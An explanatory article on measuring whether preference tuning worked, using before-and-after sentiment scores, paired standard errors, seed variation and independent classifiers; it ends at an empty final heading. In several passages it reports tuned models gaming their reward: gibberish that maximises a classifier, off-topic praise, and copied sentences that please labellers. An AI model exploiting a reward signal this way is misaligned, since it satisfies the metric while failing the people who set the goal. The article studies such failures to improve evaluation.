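# Checking preference tuning with an independent sentiment classifier

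## What is the check, and what does it mean for tuning to take effect?

Preference tuning is a stage of training that moves a language model towards outputs that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer. One way to check whether it worked is to run the same prompts through the model before and after tuning, and score both sets of outputs with a sentiment classifier, a separate model that estimates how positive a text is. The shift is the average score after tuning minus the average score before.

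The standard demonstration is Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*. It starts from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after one extra pass of training on IMDb film reviews. The model receives the first two to seven tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real review and adds up to fifteen more. A classifier scores the result, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring continuations more probable. The run takes about two hours on one graphics processor. Hugging Face then drew 16 prompts and had the model continue each one before and after tuning. The mean score rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. Since the mean after tuning is well below the median, a few of the 16 continuations must have scored far lower than the rest. These scores came from the same classifier that supplied the reward. A stricter check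 uses an independent classifier, whose errors are unrelated to those of the training signal.

*lvwerra/gpt2-imdb-pos*, Von Werra's description page for a model tuned in the same way, shows a few of the texts. Given the opening "I love John's work", the model before tuning continued with "but I actually have to write language" and scored −1.90. The tuned model continued with "and I hereby recommend this film" and scored 4.16. Another opening, "I'd never seen a", already scored 3.30 before tuning, with a continuation about a heavy, woody example of Victorian architecture.

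### What a sentiment classifier outputs

A two-class classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. For the sentence "this movie was really good!!" Hugging Face's classifier gives −2.29 for negative and 2.56 for positive. The difference, 4.85, is the log-odds that the text is positive. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts log-odds x into a probability, here 99.2%. The same sentence with "bad" in place of "good" has log-odds of −5.06 and a probability of 0.6%. Log-odds of zero mean that the classifier assigns both classes equal probability. The tutorial uses the positive logit alone as its score, which for this classifier is roughly half the log-odds.

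Any average depends on the scale used. A text that moves from 99% to 99.9% positive adds almost nothing to an average probability, but its log-odds rise by 2.3, as much as those of a text that moves from 50% to 91%. An average of log-odds can therefore rise a lot because texts that were already positive became effusive. Researchers do not all use the same scale. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores each text from −1 to 1 by subtracting the probability of negative from the probability of positive, and also counts the share of texts above zero.

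### The parts of preference tuning

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, that is, trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of how such a model behaves. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, supplied the right name and then continued with text about governors, senators and gambling law, and with calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through preference tuning and other later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

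The reference model is the exact checkpoint, or saved state, from which preference tuning starts, and it is often not the base model. In the film-review demonstration, it is GPT-2 after the extra pass over IMDb. For a chat model, it is usually a checkpoint that has already learned from example questions and answers. According to Lambert, developers now combine preference tuning with that earlier instruction stage and with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify.

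Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds three things to the reference model. The first ingredient is preference data: prompts, two or more outputs for each, and a record of which output somebody preferred. From these records developers train a reward model, commonly a copy of the language model with a new final layer that returns a single number. The usual rule for fitting it, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, sets the probability that a person prefers text A to text B at

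1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. A gap of one point predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of two points 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so a reward of zero has no fixed meaning, and a reward model can be harder to read than a classifier for which zero log-odds means an even chance.

Then comes the reinforcement-learning step. The model writes continuations, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in the early work proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Left at that, the model would drift towards whatever text happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. For a prompt x and an output y, the quantity that the algorithm raises is

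R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where r is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability of the output under the model in training, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Averaged over the tuned model's own outputs, the logarithm in that formula is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, researchers calculate how many times likelier each of many texts written by the tuned model is under that model than under the reference model, then average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats, and identical models have a divergence of zero. At 10 nats, a typical output has become about 22,000 times as likely as before, or about one and a half times as likely per token if the output is 24 tokens long. Some researchers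 report the divergence per text and others per token, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues measured about 0.018 nats per token for a GPT-2 model tuned on film reviews. Its continuations were roughly 230 tokens long, so the total is about four nats per text.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) gives three reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the outputs, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the paper's style experiments it also helped define the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

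*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training does not need a separate reward model, because the ratio of the tuned model's probability for a text to the reference model's can serve as the reward. The method, DPO, trains directly on the preference pairs and raises that ratio for preferred texts relative to rejected ones.

Hugging Face's tutorial leaves out parts of this list. The sentiment classifier supplies the reward directly, with no preference data and no reward model fitted to anyone's choices.

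### From Amazon reviews to film reviews

Hugging Face took most of its settings from an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted to study learning from human choices with a known true reward, so they simulated a human labeller. They trained a small classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its log-odds as the reward. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books, then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, each of which it continued for 24 more. The simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the higher log-odds, and a reward model learned from those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, tuning raised the classifier's score nearly as much as tuning with direct access to the classifier.

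Four years later, Rafailov and colleagues moved the test to IMDb film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on the reviews to make the reference model, generated continuations with it, and used a ready-made sentiment classifier to label which of two continuations was preferred. Across 22 training runs, they plotted the average classifier score against the KL divergence from the reference model. By this measure, a method is better if it reaches the same score with less divergence, since it has changed the model less.

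Sentiment became the usual test case for practical reasons. Labels are easy to get because people who review films and products also rate them, and the IMDb collection holds 50,000 reviews marked positive or negative. Anyone can download a trained classifier. The task also needs little preference data. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), 5,000 human labels were enough for continuing text in a given style, while summarising used 60,000. Readers can also tell whether a review has become friendlier without the expertise they would need to judge, say, a legal summary. Mild sentences are harder to compare than a rave and a complaint, though, and when Ziegler and colleagues picked the most positive of four continuations, any two of them agreed only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%).

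GPT-2 is tiny beside current models, but researchers still use the test to try out new methods. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) repeats the set-up of Rafailov and colleagues with the same kind of reference model. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) takes its reference model and classifier from the Hugging Face demonstration and replaces PPO with DPO. Both papers seem to use the test for the reason Rafailov and colleagues gave, which is that the experimenter knows the reward in full. Nobody has a fully known reward for summaries or conversation.

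### Four claims in one phrase

A statement that "the tuning took effect" can mean any of the following:

- the outputs changed;
- they changed in the intended direction;
- the preference signal caused the change;
- the change is the one people wanted.

Each claim in the list needs more evidence than the one above it, and a report that establishes one claim often reads as though it had also established the next.

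Outputs can change a great deal without moving in the intended direction. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model with human labels, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced noticeably incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English as it moved towards whatever the labellers liked least. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. KL divergence cannot detect this failure because it measures how far a model has moved, not in which direction. A sentiment classifier does measure a direction, but it might have missed this failure too, because explicit text can express positive sentiment, and labellers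 had to rate it low even then.

A change in the right direction may have some cause other than the preference signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-2 straight from pretraining writes positive continuations for 45% of prompts, that the extra pass over IMDb raises this to 60%, and that preference tuning raises it to 62%. Comparing the tuned model with the original GPT-2 would show a gain of 17 points, but 15 of them come from ordinary training on film reviews. The comparison therefore has to start from the reference model, and it has to use the same sampling settings before and after tuning. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a reduced temperature, which favours likelier tokens, and changing the temperature between measurements would alter the outputs even without training. Some of the target behaviour may also have been there before tuning. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model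 can often produce it at that stage, only not reliably, and von Werra's sentence about Victorian architecture, with its 3.30, fits that description. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of text generator, which had to complete film reviews with a requested sentiment. The starting model already succeeded 60% of the time, and tuning raised this to 99%.

The preference signal can also cause exactly the change it rewards and still produce useless text. Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their experiment with the Amazon classifier. The tuned model then answered quite different prompts with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". Its average log-odds were about 8, which is a 99.97% probability that the text is positive. The tuning clearly caused this change, and the change was in the right direction on the classifier's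 scale. Adding a reward for variety only made the gibberish more varied.

With the penalty in place, the failure is milder and harder to spot. In one excerpt from a fantasy novel, a character has just risen to her feet before a man named Gunnar, and the model trained on the Amazon classifier continues: "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The English is fine and the sentiment is positive, but the continuation reads like a hotel review. Human labellers mostly preferred the continuations of a model trained on human choices. *dFlowGRPO* guards against the cruder failure by adding the share of distinct words in the output to the reward. This lowers the reward for a string of repeated words, but not for fluent, positive text that doesn't fit the story.

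## How is the comparison run, and how large a difference counts?

The before-and-after comparison takes six steps:

1. Set aside prompts that neither model will meet in training.
2. Fix the sampling settings, the length of the completions, the scoring scale and any threshold for counting a text as positive.
3. Have both models write the same number of completions for every prompt.
4. Strip the model names from the completions, shuffle them and score them all with the same classifier.
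5. For each prompt, subtract the reference model's mean score from the tuned model's.
6. Average those differences over the prompts to get the shift, and calculate its standard error from the same differences.

Held-out prompts matter because the claim is usually about a kind of prompt, not the specific prompts used in training. Ziegler and colleagues evaluated their models on 1,024 excerpts from the test portion of their book collection. Hugging Face drew its 16 prompts from the training portion of IMDb, which had also supplied the prompts for tuning. The harm is probably small because these prompts are only two to seven tokens long, but strictly the result covers only prompts used in tuning.

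Sampling settings can differ even when the numbers in the code match. Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature of 0.7 into their starting model by dividing its raw next-token scores by 0.7, then trained and sampled at a nominal temperature of 1. Sampling both that tuned model and the original GPT-2 checkpoint at 1 would therefore compare them at different effective temperatures. Such a mismatch can reverse a result. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, compared the toxicity of GPT-2's completions about women and about men. With ten-token completions, those about women were more toxic at a temperature of 1.0, while those about men were more toxic at 0.6.

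Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for both models to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and certainty across the questions. Its average score is 67%. At a temperature of zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it is right on three quarters of the questions and wrong on the rest, and its average becomes 75%. This removes the randomness within each question, but it changes the average and makes the variance between questions about five times as large.

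Blind scoring is useful even when a program does the scoring, because people still decide which malformed outputs to drop and whether to trim repeated text. They should make those decisions before they know which model wrote each output. They should also choose the main measure in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning on harmful advice made models behave worse on unrelated questions. A preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points on one trait, self-interest. Kaplan picked that trait for further study partly because of the drop, wrote new questions for it and found a drop of 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select a measure because it showed a large effect.

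Kaplan also ran a null test, which any evaluator can repeat. Each model version answered every question twice, and he compared the two sets of answers as if they had come from different models, so the true difference was zero. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, about what chance would produce. Two samples from the same model still typically differed by about 3 points. Readings of one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so it is best to run both models on the same machine with the same software.

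### What text the classifier scores

Ziegler and colleagues and Hugging Face both scored the prompt and the completion together. Akyürek and colleagues did the same, because automatic scoring tools are often unreliable on sentence fragments. The meaning of a completion can also depend on its prompt. For example, "enjoyed a single minute of it" looks positive on its own but is negative after the prompt "I can't say that I".

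The drawback of scoring the prompt and completion together is that neither model wrote the prompt. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the prompt made up between 57% and 73% of the scored text and was the same before and after tuning. If a prompt is so positive that the classifier calls the text positive whatever follows, it contributes nothing to the shift. Scoring the completion alone avoids this and usually suits completions of several sentences, but scoring the whole text is safer for very short ones. An evaluator can easily do both, and a large gap between the results is a reason to read the completions.

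A token limit causes a related problem. It often cuts a text off in mid-sentence, and "The photography is beautiful and the cast is superb, but" will probably score higher than the finished sentence would have. These cut-offs mostly add noise if they are equally common with both models, but tuning can change sentence length, and then they distort the measured shift.

For the texts they showed to human judges, Ziegler and colleagues sampled until a continuation had a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, then cut it there. This gives more natural text but discards outputs, so the evaluator should report how many each model lost. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which tuned GPT-2 on film reviews with several algorithms, required exactly 48 new tokens from every model. Hugging Face drew a random length limit for each prompt and applied it to both models.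 These last two approaches keep the lengths comparable but can still cut texts off mid-sentence.

The effect of completion length depends on what the classifier measures. Akyürek and colleagues found completions about women 1.07 times as toxic as those about men at 10 tokens, and 1.43 times as toxic at 50. The sentiment ratio hardly changed with length. That is mildly reassuring for a sentiment check, although they compared groups of prompts, not models before and after tuning.

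### Share, probability or log-odds

A comparison can average the classifier's scores in at least three forms: yes-or-no labels at some threshold, probabilities, or log-odds. These can give conflicting results, even in an invented example with only four prompts.

| | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, probability of positive | 55% | 45% |
| Prompt 2 | 60% | 48% |
| Prompt 3 | 90% | 99.9% |
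| Prompt 4 | 90% | 99.9% |
| Share above 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Mean probability | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Mean log-odds | 1.25 | 3.38 |

Tuning halved the share of positive texts, barely changed the mean probability, and raised the mean log-odds substantially. The share fell because small drops on the first two prompts crossed the threshold, while the changes on the other two did not. Those small drops have little effect on the mean log-odds, which mostly reflects the changes on the other two prompts.

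The three measures rarely conflict this badly in real results, because sentiment classifiers tend to score most texts near 0% or 100%. The share of positive texts is the easiest to explain, and a few extreme scores cannot dominate it. It is a good fit when the question is how often the model writes something positive. Mean log-odds suit a comparison with the training reward when that reward was itself a log-odds, as it was for Ziegler and colleagues. The report can include all three with little extra work.

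### A worked example with 400 prompts

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An evaluator has 400 held-out prompts and takes one completion per prompt from each model. The classifier calls 208 of the reference model's completions positive (52%) and 284 of the tuned model's (71%). Sorting the prompts by both results gives this table:

| | Tuned: positive | Tuned: not positive | Total |
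|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: positive | 174 | 34 | 208 |
| Reference: not positive | 110 | 82 | 192 |
| Total | 284 | 116 | 400 |

The classifier gives both models' outputs the same label on 256 of the 400 prompts, so each of these contributes a difference of 0. On 110 prompts only the tuned model's output is classified as positive (+1), and on 34 only the reference model's is (−1). The shift is the mean difference, (110 − 34)/400 = 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

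The standard error describes how much the shift would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the check with 400 new prompts of the same kind and new completions. Miller's formula for two models on the same questions is

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ],

where dᵢ is the difference on prompt i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of prompts. Here the squared deviations add up to 144 − 400 × 0.19² = 129.6. Dividing by 399 and again by 400, then taking the square root, gives 0.028, so the standard error is about 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 13 to 25 points.

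An evaluator who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error for each percentage separately and combine them:

√(0.52 × 0.48/400 + 0.71 × 0.29/400) = 0.034.

The unpaired standard error is about 3.4 points, which widens the interval to roughly 12 to 26 points. The paired error is smaller because some prompts lead both models towards positive text and others lead both away from it, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt removes this shared effect. In this example the correlation between the two models' results is only 0.29, partly because each completion varies randomly. Even so, the unpaired method would need about 560 prompts to match the precision of the paired method with 400.

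A reader who has only the two published percentages can calculate the standard error of 3.4 points, which is too large whenever the models' results are positively correlated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, across many pairs of models, the paired standard error was close to the ordinary standard error of a single model's score. Using the single-model standard error as a shortcut would give 2.5 points here, a little below the true figure. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and nobody seems to have checked the shortcut on sentiment.

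Sampling is unlikely to explain a shift of 19 points with a standard error of 2.8, but it could explain a shift of 3 points. If the models again disagreed on 144 prompts, the interval for a 3-point shift would run from about −3 to 9, which is compatible with a modest gain, no effect or a small loss. The interval is also calculated as if the classifier's labels were correct, so any correction for its errors must be made separately.

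By this standard, Hugging Face's 16 prompts were too few. The tutorial calls the rise of about 1.5 in the mean score "a significant difference" but gives no standard error. If the differences between the paired scores had a standard deviation of 3, which is plausible on that scale, the standard error would be 0.75 and the interval would run from about zero to three. The tuning very likely worked, since the reward also rose over thousands of training examples, but the 16 prompts add little evidence.

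### Several completions per prompt

With five completions per prompt from each model, the evaluator has 2,000 completions per model. Using n = 2,000 in the formula would be wrong because completions of the same prompt are not independent. If a prompt happens to favour the tuned model, it will tend to do so in all five completions. Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster.

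The remedy is to average first. The evaluator takes the mean of each model's five scores on a prompt, subtracts one mean from the other, and applies the paired formula to the 400 resulting differences. Miller shows what the extra completions achieve. The variance of the shift is

(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n,

where A and B are the two models and K is the number of completions per prompt. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much a model's score varies between completions of one prompt, and ω² measures how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt. Extra completions shrink the σ terms and leave ω² alone.

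Suppose that in the running example ω² is 0.084 and the two σ² terms add up to 0.24, which gives the standard error of 2.8 points calculated above. Using five completions per prompt reduces it to 1.8 points, and adding more cannot bring it below 1.4. The mistaken calculation with n = 2,000 gives 1.3 points, which is unattainable with these 400 prompts. That figure would be correct for 2,000 different prompts with one completion each.

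New prompts are therefore the better use of the computing budget whenever they are easy to get, as openings of film reviews are. Repeated completions are worth more when prompts are limited. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level without pairing, and 8 points with it. Pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points. With ten completions per prompt, an evaluator can also distinguish between a prompt whose completions went from half positive to mostly positive and one that now produces praise every time, which is impossible with a single completion.

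Clusters arise in other ways too. An evaluator might cut several prompts from one review, or use many reviews of one film. Averaging is awkward when the groups have different sizes, and for that case Miller gives a general formula:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ],

where n now counts all the differences, c runs over the clusters and i over the differences within a cluster. If the deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the error grows. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel. In Miller's data the correction varied widely. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error of a model's score was 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

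Resampling serves the same purpose. The program draws whole clusters at random many times, recalculates the shift each time and takes the spread of the results as the error. Kaplan had six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and resampled the questions rather than the 180 paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, applies this method to repeated completions of a prompt.

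Evaluators often compare one reference model with many tuned ones, such as ten checkpoints from a training run. If none of the ten had really changed, the chance that at least one interval would exclude zero could be as high as 40%. *evalci* corrects for this with Holm's procedure, which requires the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10 and then uses a slightly higher threshold for each one after it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to a single test of whether any of several models differ. With two models, that test reduces to the paired comparison.

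### Variation between training runs

Everything so far concerns two fixed models. If the developers repeated the tuning with the same data and settings but a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), they would get a different tuned model and probably a different shift.

Ziegler and colleagues left the error bars off their main chart of human preferences because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variance. Repeating the runs with human labellers was expensive. They could easily have calculated the sampling error. A majority of three labellers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human labels to the untuned one on 88% of 1,024 excerpts, and the standard error of that figure is about one point. They suspected that randomness in the reinforcement learning also explained why one model, tuned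 to write vivid descriptions with 2,500 labels, performed poorly. Runs with the same penalty strength β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, meaning that some models had moved further from the untuned model than others, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to bring every run to the same divergence.

More prompts do not reduce this variation. Wang points out that the randomness in sampling completions is independent from prompt to prompt and averages out, while a training seed affects a model's behaviour on all prompts together. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the shift in the running example varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The observed 19 points, as an estimate of the method's average effect, then has a standard error of 4.9, and the interval runs from about 9 to 29. With 4,000 prompts instead of 400, it would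 still run from 11 to 27. Reporting only the best run also inflates the estimate, because the best of five would exceed the average by nearly 5 points through luck alone.

The closest measurements come from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, which used five seeds per setting. The untuned GPT-2 had a mean sentiment score of 0.489 on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO with a moderate limit on the KL divergence raised it to 0.602, with a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs. The gain is about nine times the standard deviation, so it would show up in practically any single run. NLPO, a PPO variant introduced in the paper, reached 0.564 under a tighter limit, with a standard deviation of 0.043. If the runs follow a normal distribution, about one in 25 would show no gain. Without a KL penalty, PPO reached 0.838, and the standard deviation rose to 0.061.

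Later work with larger models has found both stable and unstable training:

- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to train a four-billion-parameter model to describe its own internal activations. Over five seeds the average gain was 0.089 and its standard deviation 0.010.
- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training sequences with three seeds each. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on a later round of reinforcement learning differed between models.
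- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary instruction data. Every model became more harmful, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.
- Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%. The range of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data or training recipe that they had been trying to interpret.

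The last two studies used ordinary fine-tuning, not preference tuning, so their numbers do not carry over directly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the habit they were training barely depended on the seed, since all three models reasoned in Greek. A shift in sentiment may be closer to that habit than to accuracy on difficult questions. The small spread for PPO with a KL penalty fits this reading, but the much larger spread without the penalty does not.

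A full report includes both the spread between seeds and the standard error over prompts. The spread cannot replace the standard error because all the runs use the same prompts, so it doesn't measure how the results would change with a different set.

A single run can therefore show that one tuned model writes more positive text than its reference model on prompts of a certain kind. That is all a developer needs to know about a checkpoint about to be deployed. It is weaker evidence that the method would work again, though a shift several times larger than the spread in comparable experiments makes this likely. Testing whether the preference signal caused the shift requires control models. A single run is weakest as evidence that one method is better than another, because the difference is usually small and both methods' results vary between runs. Under the same KL limit, PPO scored 0.602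 and NLPO 0.611, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.023, so five runs of each are too few to establish a difference. In another set of runs in the same paper, the gap was 0.032, more than twice its standard error.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the formula for the number of runs that each method needs:

runs ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. For their own largest effect, 6.3 points, they would have needed about 11 runs of each configuration, which they could not afford. Detecting a true difference of 0.009 between PPO and NLPO would take nearly 90 runs of each.

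## When is a classifier independent of the training?

Hugging Face's demonstration is circular, because the classifier that supplied the reward also scored the results. People still copy this design. *PPO-GPT2-IMDB* (sarimahsan101, 2026), the description page of a model trained as a teaching example, describes training with the same reference model and classifier as Hugging Face, using the classifier's probability that a text is positive as the reward. On identical prompts, the mean score rose from 0.37 to 0.98, and the lowest score rose from 0.004 to 0.90.

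These figures show only that PPO raised the score it was optimising. If the score had stayed flat, the developer would have learnt something useful, probably that the code had a bug or the run was too short. But if the classifier had been faulty and had simply counted exclamation marks, training would have filled the reviews with them, and the before-and-after figures would have looked just as good. Testing on held-out prompts would not have revealed the fault, because it would have affected those scores too.

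The page describes an example of the problem. The tuned model may continue the prompt "I would not recommend this movie because" with "it is entertaining, suspenseful and a fun ride!" The classifier scores the result highly, although the second half contradicts the first. To find out how common such texts are, an evaluator needs a scorer that does not make the same mistake.

### Degrees of independence

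Evaluators can make the scorer more or less independent of the reward. This table assumes the reward came from a classifier trained on film reviews.

| Scorer | What it still shares with the reward | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| The same classifier | Everything | Nothing |
| New weights, same labelled reviews | Labels, subject matter, often the pretrained starting model | Nonsense that happens to score well under one set of weights |
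| A classifier trained on other labelled texts | The concept of sentiment, perhaps the starting model | Phrases that predict a good rating only in film reviews |
| A word list | The concept, and a reliance on single words | High-scoring text with few positive words |
| Human readers | The concept | Praise that contradicts the prompt or makes no sense |

Retraining on the same reviews is the easiest of the four alternatives and probably the weakest. If most reviews that contain "masterpiece" are favourable, any classifier that learns from them is likely to overrate "I was expecting a masterpiece". Retraining removes errors specific to one training run, but not errors like this one, which come from the reviews themselves.

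A word list counts positive and negative words, so it needs no labelled reviews. It is built very differently from a neural classifier but can still make the same mistakes. In the example about the film that the writer would not recommend, a typical list would count "recommend", "entertaining" and "fun" and call the text positive. The table is therefore only a guide to where a scorer's mistakes are likely to differ.

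### Measuring shared errors

A more direct test is to compare the two classifiers' mistakes on texts that a person has labelled. Mistakes on texts labelled not positive matter most, because tuning towards positive sentiment rewards any output that the reward classifier wrongly labels positive, but does not reward positive texts that the classifier misses.

Suppose a person reads outputs from both models and collects 500 that are not positive. The reward classifier mislabels 50 of them as positive, and the evaluation classifier mislabels 60.

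| | Evaluation classifier: right | Evaluation classifier: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward classifier: right | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Reward classifier: wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

If the errors were unrelated, both classifiers would be wrong on about 500 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 6 texts, but they are both wrong on 30. The evaluation classifier is wrong on 60% of the texts that the reward classifier gets wrong, compared with only 7% of the texts it gets right. The 60% comes from just 50 texts, so its 95% interval is wide, about 46% to 74%, but still far above 7%.

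This overlap matters because tuning can greatly increase the number of texts that the reward classifier gets wrong. In the running example with 400 prompts, the shift was 19 points. If the reward classifier wrongly called 40 of the tuned model's completions positive, and none of the reference model's, an evaluation classifier with the overlap above would also call 24 of those 40 positive, which would account for 6 of the 19 points. An evaluation classifier with unrelated errors would call about 5 of them positive, which would account for just over 1 point.

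The evaluation classifier's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors are independent of the reward classifier's. A word list that is wrong on 30% of non-positive texts, but independently of the reward classifier, would pass 12 of the 40 completions and add 3 false points. The classifier in the table is wrong on only 12% of non-positive texts but adds 6. The word list's many mistakes would also blur the real shift, but the example shows why an evaluator might want a cruder scorer alongside a good one.

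The labelled texts should come from the models under test, because two classifiers with different weaknesses on ordinary reviews can still share a weakness on the odd phrases that tuning produces. Adding extra texts that the reward classifier classifies as positive is also reasonable, since its mistakes are rare in a random sample. The comparison of 60% with 7% remains valid with these additions because each percentage covers only texts that the reward classifier classified the same way.

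### Two experimental designs

Scoring with the classifier that guided the training is sometimes the right choice. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to know how well different training methods recover a known reward. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings and used a sentiment classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per opening. For the PPO runs, they trained a separate reward model on the pairs. They then scored the tuned model's outputs with the classifier, which could reveal text that the learned reward model overrated. In another version, PPO used the classifier's score directly. DPO, trained only on the pairs, still achieved a better trade-off between score and KL divergence.

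In that experiment the classifier's score defines success, so the classifier cannot be wrong. The result supports a claim about training methods, but it is much weaker evidence that people would find the reviews more positive, because for that claim the scoring is as circular as Hugging Face's. Rafailov and colleagues chose a larger classifier because the rewards from the default one seemed "somewhat inaccurate". Hugging Face's demonstration probably used that default classifier, so its scores deserve some extra caution.

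Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, used one classifier to steer the text and another to score it. They altered the probabilities of the next token during generation rather than tuning the language models. FUDGE, one of the methods they tested, favours tokens that a classifier predicts will lead to the desired kind of text. They built this classifier by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a pretrained model for analysing text, on IMDb reviews. They scored the text with a sentiment classifier that other researchers had released in a toolkit for social media.

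The task was to continue 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive way. Llama-2-13b scored 0.264 on average when prompted for a positive review, and adding the steering classifier raised this to 0.328. The steering classifier added 0.087 on two other models. Since the steering never used the scoring classifier, these modest gains are better evidence of a change in sentiment than the jump from 0.37 to 0.98. But both classifiers started from RoBERTa-base, so they may share weaknesses from its pretraining.

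The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose between continuations, and its choices did not always match the sentiment scores. On Llama-2-13b, a method called PREADD scored slightly higher than the researchers' basic method, 0.398 against 0.393, but GPT-4 preferred the researchers' method in 41% of cases and PREADD in 35%. Both scorers may have been right, because the researchers told GPT-4 to consider relevance as well as sentiment, and a continuation can be more cheerful but less relevant. It is worth checking that two scorers used the same criteria before treating a disagreement as an error by one of them.

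### Human raters

The same problem can arise with human judges. Ziegler and colleagues bought their training labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and used Scale's labellers again to judge the finished models. They describe this as "perilous". Such an evaluation shows that the model learned to produce what those labellers choose, but their choices may differ from what the researchers care about, and training encourages the model to exploit any difference.

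When picking the most positive of four continuations, the researchers chose the same text as the labellers only 38% of the time, while they agreed with each other about 60% of the time. In a separate experiment on summaries, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the original. The researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The labellers preferred these summaries even to ones that people had written.

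Reusing labellers can also bias a comparison between two models. Scale's labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the Amazon classifier by 77% to 23%. Only the first model had learned from the choices of the same pool of labellers, which gave it an advantage. It may well have been better anyway, given the second model's hotel-review style, but new raters would have given a fairer estimate of the margin. Ziegler and colleagues published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

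New raters are not fully independent if they work from the old instructions. For example, instructions that equate positive sentiment with enthusiasm will lead any group to reward effusive text. An evaluator can write a different question for the new raters, such as which of two texts sounds happier, and include some pairs in which the more enthusiastic text makes less sense.

### Language models as judges

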